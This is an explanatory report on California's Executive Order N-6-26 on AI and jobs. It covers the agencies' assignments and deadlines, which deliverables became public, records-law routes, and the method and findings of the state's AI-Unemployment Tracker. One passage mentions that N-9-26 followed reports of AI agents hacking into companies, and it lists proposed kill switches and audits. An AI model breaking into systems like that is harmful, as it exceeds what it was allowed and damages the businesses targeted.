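# California agencies' recommendations on AI and jobs under Executive Order N-6-26

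## What the order asked of state agencies, and by when

On 21 May 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26*, which told state agencies to study how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect workers, and to propose policies. The main proposals were due 180 days later, on 17 November 2026, all from the Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA, or the Labor Agency), which oversees the state's job training and unemployment programs. The agency had to give Newsom recommendations for updating the state's layoff-notice law, a review of severance and other support for people who lose their jobs, a workplan for getting more people into employment insurance programs, and recommendations for steering unemployed workers into training. It also had to promote volunteer and service work for the long-term unemployed. No public text of these submissions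 had been found by 6 December 2026, and the order does not require anyone to publish them.

Technology companies were cutting thousands of jobs in the months before Newsom signed N-6-26. In February the payments company Block cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and its chief executive credited AI tools (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Cisco's plan to cut nearly 4,000 jobs followed in mid-May (KTVU, 2026, *Cisco to cut thousands of jobs as CEO signals ‘hard decisions’*), and Meta began laying off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, the day before Newsom signed (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*). Snap and Cloudflare also made cuts (Fortune, 2026). Newsom had a political reason to act as well. CalMatters (2026) reported that union leaders had pledged in February to withhold support from a 2028 presidential campaign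 unless he protected workers from AI. His earlier AI orders had mostly concerned the government's own use of the technology. N-12-23, of September 2023, led to guidelines for buying and using generative AI, and N-5-26, of 30 March 2026, dealt with safeguards that companies selling to the state might have to attest to (State of California, *Executive Order N-5-26*). N-6-26 came in Newsom's last year in office, since governors may serve only two four-year terms (California State Assembly, *The Executive Branch*). On 3 November voters chose Xavier Becerra to succeed him (Kuang, 2026, *It’s official*), so anything the Labor Agency handed over on time reached a governor with about seven weeks left in office.

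### What an executive order can and cannot do

The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992) explains executive orders, mostly by quoting a 1980 opinion. An executive order is a formal written directive that the Governor uses to guide subordinate officers in carrying out the law. The power to issue one comes from the state constitution, which makes the Governor responsible for seeing that the laws are faithfully executed, and from a statute under which the Governor supervises all executive officers. Because of the separation of powers, a governor may not use an order to amend a statute or qualify how it operates. Attorney General opinions do not bind the courts, but this one rests on a 1909 California Supreme Court decision.

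The extent of the Governor's authority over other officials is debatable. SCOCAblog's *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order* argues that it reaches even the separately elected Attorney General. But that authority is still within the executive branch, and the article accepts that courts have the final word on the law and that the Legislature can take back powers it granted by statute. The exception is a declared emergency, when the Emergency Services Act gives the Governor all of the state's police power. SCOCAblog reports, with some disapproval, that an appeals court upheld this delegation. Newsom declared no emergency in N-6-26 and cited only his general authority under the constitution and statutes.

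The order put no new duty on private employers. A company planning layoffs in June 2026 had to give the same notice as in April. Newsom could not rewrite the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (Cal-WARN), which requires advance notice of mass layoffs, so he asked for recommendations on it. The Legislature amended the act before the recommendations were due, through SB 951, which adds AI disclosures to layoff notices. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a summary by the employment law firm Littler.

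Newsom stated in the order's closing clause that it creates no rights or benefits "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, its agencies or its employees. The March order ends with the same words. If the Labor Agency missed a deadline, the Governor could insist that it comply, but a laid-off worker could not sue based on the order.

### The fourteen paragraphs

The order gave most of the work to the Labor Agency and the Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs unemployment insurance and publishes job statistics. It gave the assignments on small business and employee ownership to the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz). It also names the Jobs First Council three times. The council belongs to a state program that pays regions to write their own economic plans.

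| Paragraph | Task | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review academic research on AI and California's labor market, including unequal effects on demographic groups and early warning signals | Labor Agency, GO-Biz, Department of Finance | 19 August | Review to the Governor |
| 2 | Propose updates to Cal-WARN | Labor Agency | 17 November | Recommendations to the Governor |
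| 3a | Review the safety net for displaced workers: severance, stock, subsidized jobs, practice abroad | Labor Agency | 17 November | Review to the Governor, with "any recommendations" |
| 3b | Raise awareness of and enrollment in employment insurance such as Work Sharing, which pays part of an unemployment benefit to workers whose hours are cut | Labor Agency | 17 November | Workplan to the Governor |
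| 3c | Promote and enhance service opportunities for the long-term unemployed | Labor Agency, with the Governor's service office | 17 November | Action; no document specified |
| 3d | Improve links between unemployed workers and training | Labor Agency, with the Jobs First Council | 17 November | Recommendations to the Governor |
| 4 | Review how collective bargaining deals with new technologies | Labor Agency | 15 October | Review; no recipient specified |
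| 5, first part | Review existing training programs | Labor Agency | 15 October | Review; no recipient specified |
| 5, second part | Develop an AI playbook for helping dislocated workers, and advise local workforce boards on using federal training money for AI literacy | EDD, with the local boards | No separate date | Playbook and technical assistance |
| 6 | Summarize what businesses report about technology and hiring | EDD | Twice a year through 2027 | Part of the California Labor Market Review |
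| 7 | Launch a dashboard of AI's effects on employment, using unemployment insurance data | EDD | 19 August | Dashboard |
| 8 | Support regions with persistently high unemployment | Jobs First Council | None | Work with local leaders |
| 9 | Find ways to steer AI development toward the public good | Government Operations Agency | 15 October | Options and recommendations to the Governor |
| 10 | Evaluate and, where appropriate, support worker ownership | GO-Biz and its small-business office | None | Evaluation and support |
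| 11 | Help businesses adopt AI | GO-Biz | None | Education and outreach |
| 12 | Evaluate workforce preparation and on-the-job training | Colleges and universities | None | A request, not an instruction |
| 13 | Use the state's single online platform to help residents find services | Health and Human Services Agency, with others | None | Service improvements |
| 14 | Feed in the findings of Engaged California, the state's online public consultation | All departments and agencies | None | Input to the other work |

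Paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 7 of the order set deadlines of 90 or 180 days from its signing on 21 May, which fall on 19 August and 17 November. Paragraphs 4, 5 and 9 set a deadline of 15 October. The research review was due first, then the reviews of union contracts and training programs, and a month later the proposals, which could draw on those reviews.

### Reading the verbs

The order explicitly names the Governor as the recipient of six assignments (paragraphs 1, 2, 3a, 3b, 3d and 9), but their requirements vary considerably. Paragraph 2 required the Labor Agency to produce recommendations. Paragraph 3a required it to produce a review "and any recommendations", so a survey of severance practice that recommended nothing would arguably have met the instruction. The comparison with other countries is required only "to the extent practicable". Paragraph 3b calls for a workplan to enroll more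 people in existing programs, not a proposal for a new benefit.

For the union-contract and training reviews, Newsom's order required the Labor Agency only to "review" and didn't mention a report. The agency could have finished both in October without producing anything an outsider could recognize as finished work. The order also doesn't make clear whether EDD's playbook was due by 15 October. That date appears in the sentence about the Labor Agency's training review, and the next sentence, which covers the playbook, gives no date. The deadline could be read as applying to the whole paragraph.

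Six paragraphs (8 and 10 through 14) have no deadline, so it is hard to call the work they require late. Paragraph 6 has a schedule that runs nearly a year into Becerra's term, and he could keep or drop it.

Paragraphs 2 and 3, the ones due on 17 November, don't mention AI, although the recitals make clear that AI prompted the work. The Cal-WARN recommendations are to respond to "emerging industry trends", and the safety-net review concerns "displaced workers", regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Labor Agency could therefore propose changes for laid-off workers generally, without having to decide which of them had lost their jobs to AI. Paragraph 9, which went to the Government Operations Agency, has the boldest language. Its options could include "voluntary or mandatory programs" directing part of AI companies' revenue to beneficial uses of AI. A mandatory program would presumably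 need legislation.

### Who gets to read the results

Newsom ordered "widespread publicity" for the order itself but not for the work it requires. The dashboard is the only new product that is inherently public, and EDD had it running by late June, well before the 19 August deadline (Meberg, 2026, *California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI*). The summaries of business feedback should also become public, because they go into a jobs report that EDD already publishes. Everything addressed to the Governor could remain unpublished.

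It is less clear whether someone could force its release. California's Public Records Act opens most state records on request, but *Government Code section 7928.000* exempts "correspondence of and to the Governor". Brandon Rittiman, who had requested messages between the head of the Public Utilities Commission and the Governor's staff, argued that this exemption covers only letters from outside government. In *Rittiman v. Public Utilities Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that it also covers correspondence from state agencies. Rittiman never argued that the messages weren't correspondence, so the court did not have to decide exactly what the term includes. It did distinguish correspondence from other kinds of writing, such as calendars, the Governor's private memos, and legislative analyses prepared inside the Governor's office for its own use. A formal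 review or workplan that an agency sends to the Governor could plausibly be classified either way.

The exemption permits secrecy but does not require it. On 18 November, one day after the labor deadline, the Governor's office released a full report on AI safety that the Government Operations Agency wrote under a different order. The office announced the report in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

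### The order and its press release

Many people will know N-6-26 through the Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), whose summary lists "severance standards" and "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state would explore. Neither phrase is in the order. The order mentions severance once, as an example of the policies and practices the Labor Agency was to review, and a severance standard would be one of many possible recommendations.

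Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in assets such as shares or a public wealth fund. Newsom was keen on the idea, saying "We don't need charity, we need ownership" (Wang, 2026, *CA eyes AI regulation as Newsom orders new workforce protections*). The order comes closest to it in a recital praising "universal access to capital" through CalKIDS, the state's savings accounts for children, and in paragraph 10, on employee-owned companies. Employee ownership is much narrower than a stake for every resident, and it does nothing for people without jobs.

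The announcement also differs from the order in smaller ways that matter to anyone checking whether the work was done. The Governor's office promised business feedback in the "monthly jobs report", but the order requires it from EDD twice a year. The office also promised "stronger tracking of hiring and payroll trends", though the order does not mention payroll. It described "creating" a single online platform, which the order treats as already existing. Paragraph 4 of the order frames the review of collective bargaining neutrally, while the announcement describes a search for ways bargaining "has delivered positive outcomes for workers". A bullet on severance further down the announcement follows the order's wording more closely.

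News coverage often repeated the summary or added to it. Insurance Journal's *Gov. Newsom Issues Executive Order to Prep Workers, Businesses for AI Disruption* (2026) presented the list almost word for word as the content of the order. The Miami Herald reported that agencies would have to draft regulations, which no paragraph of the order requires, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a study of universal basic income, which is not in the order either. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026) more accurately reported that agencies would study AI's effects on the workforce and recommend policies.

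## Which assignments were delivered, and what was made public

By 6 December 2026, EDD had published its dashboard, and Newsom had released the report on the public consultation that agencies were supposed to draw on. Web and news searches did not find the research review due in August, the Government Operations Agency's options for steering AI toward the public good (due 15 October), or any of the Labor Agency's 17 November submissions. The searches did not cover each agency's own list of publications, so they could have missed a document that an agency posted without announcing it. The table shows the status on 6 December, and "Not checked" means the searches did not cover that item.

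| Paragraph | Task | Due in 2026 | Status | Related public activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Review of research on AI and jobs | 19 August | No public trace found | None found |
| 2 | Cal-WARN recommendations | 17 November | No public trace found | None found |
| 3a | Safety-net review | 17 November | No public trace found | None found |
| 3b | Workplan on employment insurance | 17 November | No public trace found | None found |
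| 3c | Service opportunities for the long-term unemployed | 17 November | No public trace found | None found |
| 3d | Recommendations on links to training | 17 November | No public trace found | None found |
| 4 | Review of collective bargaining | 15 October | Not checked | None known |
| 5, first part | Review of training programs | 15 October | Not checked | AI literacy pilot, by July |
| 5, second part | AI playbook and help for local workforce boards | No separate date | Not checked | Grant for a statewide strategy, by 25 June |
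| 6 | Summaries of business feedback | Twice a year through 2027 | Not checked | None known |
| 7 | Dashboard | 19 August | Published 25 June | Monthly updates scheduled |
| 8 | Support for high-unemployment regions | None | Not checked | None known |
| 9 | Options for public-good AI | 15 October | No public trace found | None found |
| 10 | Worker ownership | None | Not checked | None known |
| 11 | Help for businesses adopting AI | None | Not checked | None known |
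| 12 | Request to colleges and universities | None | Not checked | None known |
| 13 | Single online platform for services | None | Not checked | AskCA tool, 9 September, credited to another order |
| 14 | Use of the Engaged California findings | None | Findings released 13 October | Agencies' use of them unknown |

### The dashboard and some partial matches

The dashboard is the only assignment whose delivery an outsider can fully confirm. Newsom announced it on 25 June in the Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (2026). The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* lets anyone download the underlying figures and lists monthly updates through 14 January 2027. The launch date is less clear, because the department's blog post about the tracker, the California Employment Development Department's *Introducing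 The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), is dated 24 July, and an undated press statement, the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, puts the launch in July. The department met its deadline whether the launch was in June or July.

Researchers at the California Policy Lab, a University of California research center, analyzed the state's own unemployment claims for a report released with the tracker, according to the lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends*. Paragraph 1 required a review of other researchers' academic work, so this report can't substitute for that review, though the agencies responsible could have used it in preparing one. EDD also notes on the tracker's page that the lab's findings do not necessarily reflect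 the views of its labor statistics division.

It is less clear whether the playbook for helping dislocated workers was delivered. In the same June announcement, the Governor reported a grant of nearly $750,000 to the California Workforce Association for a statewide AI strategy that would help local workforce boards prepare workers for new jobs. This overlaps with paragraph 5, which told EDD to develop the playbook with those boards. The strategy may turn out to be the playbook, or to contain it, but neither the Governor's office nor EDD has called it that in these announcements. By late July the Labor Agency had also launched AI-Ready California, a pilot program that awards small credentials in AI literacy. EDD mentioned the pilot in its statement on the state's response to AI, but the pilot is a training program, not the review of training programs that paragraph 5 requested from the Labor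 Agency.

It is also unclear whether AskCA, the AI-powered tool for residents that the state launched on 9 September, resulted from paragraph 13. It sounds like the single online platform in that paragraph, which was meant to help people find government services. But the Governor of California's *Government, made easier* (2026) credits it to the March order on state purchasing and use of AI. AskCA could serve both orders, but counting it as a result of paragraph 13 would be a guess without a statement from the Health and Human Services Agency, which led the work under that paragraph.

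### What the silence on the November submissions shows

The public record shows fairly little about whether the Labor Agency met its deadline. The agency had to deliver the documents only to Newsom, so people outside government could not tell whether it delivered all of them on 17 November, delivered them late, or delivered only some.

Press coverage also gives little evidence of whether the recommendations were made public. The law firm Duane Morris had told employers that the layoff-notice and safety-net items would be due on 17 November, so at least some people were tracking the deadline. On 3 December Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, surveyed state rules on AI and layoffs for Newsweek. She covered SB 951 but no Labor Agency recommendations on Cal-WARN, which would have been relevant had they been public. But her article was mostly about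 laws that governors had already signed, so she could easily have left out a set of proposals.

The missing August review is a bit more significant because in May the Governor of California had promoted it as "a new report" that would help fill gaps in public knowledge, which suggests that his office expected people to read it. More than three months after the due date, no copy had turned up. The agencies may still have met the deadline, but the public had not received the report that the announcement led it to expect.

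Outsiders can more easily check on reports that the Legislature requires, because the state keeps an online register of agency reports with fields for the due date, the filing date and a link to the document. One entry is for a report required by statute, the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, which concerns a plan for a public computing facility called CalCompute. The entry lists the Legislature as the recipient and 1 January 2027 as the due date, so anyone can check in January whether the agency has filed. Work that a governor orders for his own use may never appear in the register, but it would be worth looking.

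### The safety report of 18 November

The AI safety report that Newsom released on 18 November responds to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed on 18 September after revelations that AI agents had hacked into companies. It is easy to confuse with the work under N-6-26 because the Government Operations Agency wrote it and also had to give Newsom the public-good options under paragraph 9 of N-6-26.

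N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider at least four changes: placing independent auditors inside AI companies' labs, having independent bodies verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and widening the definition of incidents that companies must report. The proposals in the Governor of California's 18 November release follow that list closely. They include independent testing, emergency shutdowns and broader incident reporting, and add a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. A day later, the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) confirmed that the recommendations were "developed under his September executive order".

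None of the proposals listed in the release deals with layoffs, severance or training. They also don't match the request in paragraph 9 of N-6-26 for ways the state could encourage socially useful AI that companies would not build for profit alone. N-6-26 and N-9-26 both include a recital about "more broadly sharing the economic benefits with workers", but none of the three instructions in N-9-26 concerns jobs.

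N-9-26 did not require publication either, but Newsom published the safety report within two days of its deadline. Governor-elect Becerra responded by calling it "a starting point that I will build on" and promising to move quickly with the Legislature. If Newsom had received labor proposals he was equally keen to promote, one might expect him to have released them by 6 December. I put limited weight on this because the safety report followed a run of alarming incidents, and the labor proposals were less urgent.

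### How an outsider could find out

A reporter or legislator could ask the Labor Agency whether and when it delivered the documents. If it won't answer, anyone can request them under the California Public Records Act without giving a reason. Government Code section 7922.535 gives an agency 10 days to decide whether it has records that it must release and to tell the requester. In unusual circumstances, such as a need to consult another agency, it can take up to 14 more days. A request sent on Monday 7 December should get an answer by 17 December, or by 31 December with the full extension, before Newsom leaves office. The documents could take longer. The agency must estimate when it will provide them, but the act sets no fixed deadline.

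The Labor Agency's most obvious ground for refusing to release the November submissions is the exemption for correspondence to the Governor. Sending the request to the agency instead of the Governor's office would not avoid the exemption, since Rittiman lost after sending his request to the Public Utilities Commission.

The agency could also use the act's general balancing test, in section 7922.000, which lets it withhold a record if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. In *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991), the California Supreme Court applied this test to let Governor George Deukmejian withhold his appointment calendars from the Los Angeles Times, reasoning that their release would expose how he made decisions. Advice on a policy that a governor has not yet settled seems at least as sensitive as a calendar. The argument is weaker for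 factual material, such as a comparison of severance practices in other countries. The act also generally requires an agency to release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones. A third exemption covers preliminary drafts and internal memoranda that an agency does not ordinarily keep, but it fits finished recommendations poorly.

Public records requests seem more likely to succeed for the reviews of collective bargaining and training programs. N-6-26 does not name the Governor as their recipient, so the Labor Agency may have kept them as working documents and never sent them as correspondence. The agency also had to consult unions and employer groups on the bargaining review. If it showed them the text, it may have lost the right to withhold it, because disclosing an exempt record to one member of the public generally waives the exemption for everyone.

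Even a refusal could help settle whether the work exists, because an agency that has no such document would normally say so, while claiming an exemption implies that it has something to withhold. But agencies don't have to list the records they withhold, and they can word their replies vaguely. A requester who thinks a refusal is wrong can sue, and the agency pays the legal fees if it loses. In January, Becerra could make a request unnecessary by telling the Labor Agency to publish the work.

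### The Engaged California consultation

Newsom opened the consultation to every Californian on 7 May, two weeks before he signed N-6-26. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, people signed up online, created a profile, and answered questions about their experience with AI at work and its likely effect on the economy. They could also suggest government actions. In the second, the state would select a smaller group, representative of California's workforce, to discuss those ideas and possible policies in live forums.

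On its sign-up page, Engaged California (2026) focused on jobs, asking whether AI would displace educated workers, eliminate entry-level jobs or widen the wage gap, especially for people of color. It also brought up trust in AI's work, ethics and privacy. The questionnaire closed on 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and the small-group discussions followed.

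Newsom announced the resulting report on 13 October. A Newsroom America article based on his office's release, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), lists the three themes that drew the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how AI can be used safely. Individual participants called for transparency around data centers, bias testing before companies release models, and more peer-reviewed research. The article doesn't give the number of participants. Because people chose whether to answer the questionnaire, even a very large response could have overrepresented those with strong views about AI.

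Surprisingly, none of the three leading themes is about jobs. The headline findings bear more directly on AI safety and data centers, and would not have helped the Labor Agency much in deciding, say, how much notice a laid-off worker should get. The full report may cover layoffs or retraining in more depth. The article connects the findings to Newsom's wider AI policy, including laws on frontier models and children's use of chatbots, but does not mention N-6-26.

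The timing also limited what agencies could do with the report. Jeffery Marino, director of the state's Office of Data and Innovation, had told Government Technology that it would come out in September. It appeared nearly two months after the August research review was due and two days before the 15 October deadlines. The Labor Agency then had five weeks to use it in the November submissions. Agencies may have seen the responses earlier, since the questionnaire had closed in July. In *California wants to hear from you on AI*, the office had told prospective participants only that their input "could inform the state's next steps", and paragraph 14 required agencies to use the findings only "to the extent practicable". Participants can't tell whether their answers influenced the labor proposals until those proposals are published.

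## How the state measures job losses linked to AI

EDD's AI-Unemployment Tracker is a public dashboard that compares unemployment claims across jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. The report published with it, *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), found no statewide surge through May 2026 in claims from the occupations most exposed to AI, but it did find higher claims among college graduates, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. The tracker's monthly figures through October also show no surge. However, the tracker counts only people who lose a job and then claim benefits, so it would miss most of AI's effect if AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer people.

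### From a benefit claim to an exposure score

The California Employment Development Department (EDD) collects the underlying data when people apply for unemployment insurance. Workers qualify if they lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. They can receive up to half their former weekly pay, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. Applicants pick their last occupation from a standard list, and EDD warns that nobody verifies the choice. The tracker counts new claims and claims that people reopen after going back to work for a while, so one person can appear more than once in a year.

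The researchers then give each occupation two scores. The first, potential exposure, estimates how much of the work a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could speed up. It comes from a 2024 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who rated 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 if the model could not halve the time even with that software. An occupation's score is the average of its task ratings, with more weight on the important tasks.

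Hyman and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with casino cage operators, who exchange chips for cash. In their simplified version, the job has three equally important tasks: recording sales (1), executing sales (0.5) and logging phone calls (0). The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. According to the California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), this means that AI could affect about half of the job's tasks on average. It is not the probability that a cage operator will lose the job.

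The second score, observed exposure, is based on how people used Anthropic's AI model Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Anthropic's researchers estimated the share of conversations that involved each task. The lab divides each task's share equally among the occupations that include it, then adds up each occupation's shares. If 60% of conversations were about recording sales, and two occupations include that task, each would get 30 points from it.

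Observed exposure shows only how much people use Claude for one occupation's tasks relative to another's, and it is skewed toward software because so many Claude users work in technology. Observed and potential exposure are moderately correlated (0.55) but can differ a lot for a given job. For example, telephone operators score 89.5% on potential exposure and zero on observed exposure.

The lab loses some detail when it matches scores to claims. EDD's claim records use an older list of occupations, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, and each of its three-digit codes can cover several modern occupations. The lab averages the scores of those occupations, weighted by how many Californians worked in each in May 2021. One code covers bookkeepers, secretaries, stock clerks and sports officials. Its average potential score is 0.533, which puts the whole code in the high-exposure group. Stock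 clerks alone score only 0.182, so a stock clerk whose claim has that code is counted as highly exposed even though the job is not.

The high-exposure group consists of jobs with scores in the top quarter (0.49 or more on the potential measure), such as customer service representatives and software developers. Jobs with scores in the bottom quarter, such as truck drivers and nursing assistants, are low-exposure, and the rest are moderate. Because the groups are defined by score, the high-exposure group's share of claims can differ from a quarter. High-exposure jobs accounted for 30.3% of claims from 2023 to 2025 on the potential measure and 38% on the observed measure.

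AI has improved a great deal since researchers produced these scores, so some jobs in the moderate group may now belong in the high one. Hyman and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the statewide analysis with an updated Claude measure from March 2026, and still found no break in the trend. Narrowing the definition of high exposure, down to the top 1% of scores, made the spikes sharper but didn't change the overall trends.

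### How the tracker compares groups over time

Users can break the claims down by age, education, gender, industry, race and ethnicity, and region. For each group, the tracker shows the number of claims, the share from each exposure level, and the average exposure score. Its 14 regions are the ones the state uses to plan job training, which should help officials direct money to the right local boards.

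The tracker assigns people to the region where they live, not where they worked, and the "Bay Area" in the lab's findings covers only San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties. Someone who lost a job in San Francisco but lives in Oakland therefore counts as part of the rest of California. The age charts leave out people aged 16 to 25 because they filed too few claims to show a clear trend, but the downloadable file includes them.

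To compare groups of different sizes, the lab sets each group's claims in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 100. It can then subtract one group's index from another's in any other month:

Gap in month t = 100 × (H(t) / H(0) − L(t) / L(0))

H and L are three-month averages of claims from high- and low-exposure jobs, and month 0 is November 2022. If high-exposure claims rise from 10,000 to 12,500 and low-exposure claims rise from 20,000 to 22,000, the indexes are 125 and 110, and the gap is 15 points.

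The subtraction removes the effects of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession, but not of something that mainly affects one group, such as a slump in the technology industry. The lab has only one figure per group per month, so it could not calculate the usual margins of error for these gaps. Hyman and colleagues describe the exercise as "purely descriptive" and do not present the gaps as estimates of what ChatGPT caused.

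### What the claims have shown so far

Outside the pandemic surge, claims from the three exposure groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026. The share from high-exposure jobs rose from 27.8% in 2017–2019 to 30.3% in 2023–2025, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase. They note that this fits a Yale analysis of national survey data and a Danish study of companies that adopted AI, neither of which found clear effects on employment.

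The early signs of job losses linked to AI are in smaller groups. Among people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed jobs, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. Some of that increase was probably seasonal, since claims from exposed jobs tend to rise mid-year. But claims were still about 16,000 in May 2026, long after the 2023 peak and above the November 2022 level.

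The California Policy Lab's press release gives nearly the same numbers for people with master's degrees and PhDs as the report gives for people with bachelor's degrees. The report's version looks right, because people with bachelor's degrees filed 32% of new high-exposure claims in 2023–2025, or 16,000 of roughly 50,000 a month. Those with graduate degrees filed about 14%, or 7,000 a month.

The Bay Area provides some of the strongest evidence. High-exposure claims there had followed a similar path to those in the rest of the state before ChatGPT's release, but afterwards they rose by more than 50% and stayed high by comparison. Hyman and colleagues conclude that the continued high exposure of Bay Area claims "indicates AI-related developments have played a role". That seems too strong given their caution elsewhere. The average exposure of Bay Area claims began rising several months before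 ChatGPT's release. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring rapidly during the pandemic, and high interest rates may have contributed.

Statewide, high-exposure claims also rose in two industries with many technology workers. They stayed elevated in professional services, which employs many software developers, but in the information industry they had returned to their earlier level by the time the lab published its results. The disruption there may have been temporary, or companies may have already made their cuts.

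The lab found no large differences by age, gender, race or ethnicity, with a partial exception for Asian workers. On the potential measure, their claims from high-exposure jobs rose by more than 25% through July 2023 and stayed elevated through May 2026. The difference was smaller on the observed measure, and their claims from low-exposure jobs also rose somewhat, so AI may not be the explanation.

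Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) put the tracker's launch in late June, in line with Newsom's announcement of 25 June. EDD's July date may refer to the first monthly update, which was due on 24 July. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) gives these figures for claims from high-exposure jobs:

| Data month, 2026 | Potential measure | Observed measure | Seasonally adjusted? |
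|---|---|---|---|
| June | 52,300 | 70,300 | No |
| July | 52,800 | 72,500 | No |
| August | 52,200 | 71,800 | No |
| September | 49,900 | 65,300 | No |
| September | 50,500 | 65,800 | Yes |
| October | 49,800 | 64,500 | Yes |

All figures are three-month averages. The lab switched to seasonally adjusted figures in its October update, so October is comparable only with the adjusted September row. Claims fell by a little over 1% on the potential measure and by 2% on the observed one, and the lab considered both changes normal. In its September update, the lab wrote that seasonally adjusted claims had risen, but it listed unadjusted figures that had fallen. Both can be true if claims usually drop at that time of year. The lab plans to release the November figures on 17 December.

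### Does it work as an early warning?

Newsom called the tracker "an early warning system" in the Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026). His office expects the state to use it to decide where people most need help with job searches, retraining or health coverage. Each month's data appear about two weeks into the next month or soon after, which is fast for an official statistic. Unlike a layoff notice, which comes before people lose their jobs, the data appear afterward.

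The lab tested the approach on six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. It took the planned layoff dates from the employers' official notices and looked for claims from former workers. Claims across the six companies had been around 100 a week, but they jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among people in highly exposed jobs, and stayed high for several weeks. After allowing for normal turnover, the researchers estimated that about 58% of the affected workers filed within 10 weeks.

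This is good evidence that many laid-off technology workers claim benefits, which some people had doubted. It is weaker evidence that the tracker would reveal an unknown problem, because the researchers already knew which employers to look at and when. They also had access to records that identify the employer, while the public tracker has no employer breakdown.

A rough calculation suggests that if California employers laid off an extra 4,000 highly exposed workers in one month, the statewide figure would barely change. That is about as many people as Block cut across the whole company in February. If 58% of them filed, they would add 2,320 claims and raise the three-month average by about 770, or 1.5%. The lab treated a fall of 700 in the same average in October as ordinary fluctuation. The layoffs might be easier to see in the figures for one region or industry.

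### Jobs that disappear without a layoff

A company can also shrink without producing any claims. For example, a company might have 1,000 customer service workers, 15% of whom quit or retire each year. If it starts using AI to answer routine calls and stops replacing people who leave, it will have 850 workers after one year, about 722 after two, and about 614 after three. It will have eliminated 386 jobs, nearly 40% of the department, without laying anyone off. People who quit voluntarily generally can't collect unemployment insurance, so the tracker wouldn't show these losses. Laying off the same 386 people would produce about 224 claims, based on the lab's 58% estimate.

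The people most harmed in this example are those who would have filled those 386 vacancies. A graduate who can't find a first job has no earnings record to base a claim on, and someone who stays in a worse job because better ones are no longer available can't file a claim either.

Attrition could even make the tracker's numbers look better, because the tracker doesn't divide claims by the number of people working in each occupation. If 100,000 people work in an occupation and 1% file a claim each month, that makes 1,000 claims a month. If employers leave vacancies unfilled until the occupation shrinks to 80,000 people, and the same share file claims, the total falls to 800.

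The data also leave out most self-employed people, including gig workers. This matters for occupations such as translation, which scores 88% on potential exposure and has many freelancers. The data miss immigrants whose legal status makes them ineligible, as well as people who find new work quickly, give up looking, or don't know they can claim.

Hyman and colleagues found no unusual rise in claims from younger people, although they cite earlier research that found companies reducing entry-level staff in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. This didn't surprise them, because younger workers are less likely to qualify for benefits or to know about them. The tracker is therefore weakest for a group that other research suggests AI may be hurting first.

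Even when claims rise, the exposure scores can't show that AI was the reason. A software developer's claim counts as highly exposed whatever caused the job loss. In N-6-26, the state called for a dashboard "showing AI's impacts on employment", which is more than any existing data can provide. The California Policy Lab acknowledges in its FAQ that no dataset can definitively show whether AI caused a particular job loss.

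### What other sources add

Studies of company headcounts cover some of what claims miss. The earlier research on entry-level staff measured how many people companies employed, so its results could reflect unfilled vacancies as well as layoffs. But a smaller headcount doesn't show how much of the drop came from layoffs, people leaving or slower hiring.

Hyman and colleagues argue that the higher claims they found among graduates and Bay Area workers mean companies were laying people off as well as hiring less. The link to the headcount studies is indirect, though, because those studies found losses among entry-level workers, while the lab saw no unusual rise in claims from younger people.

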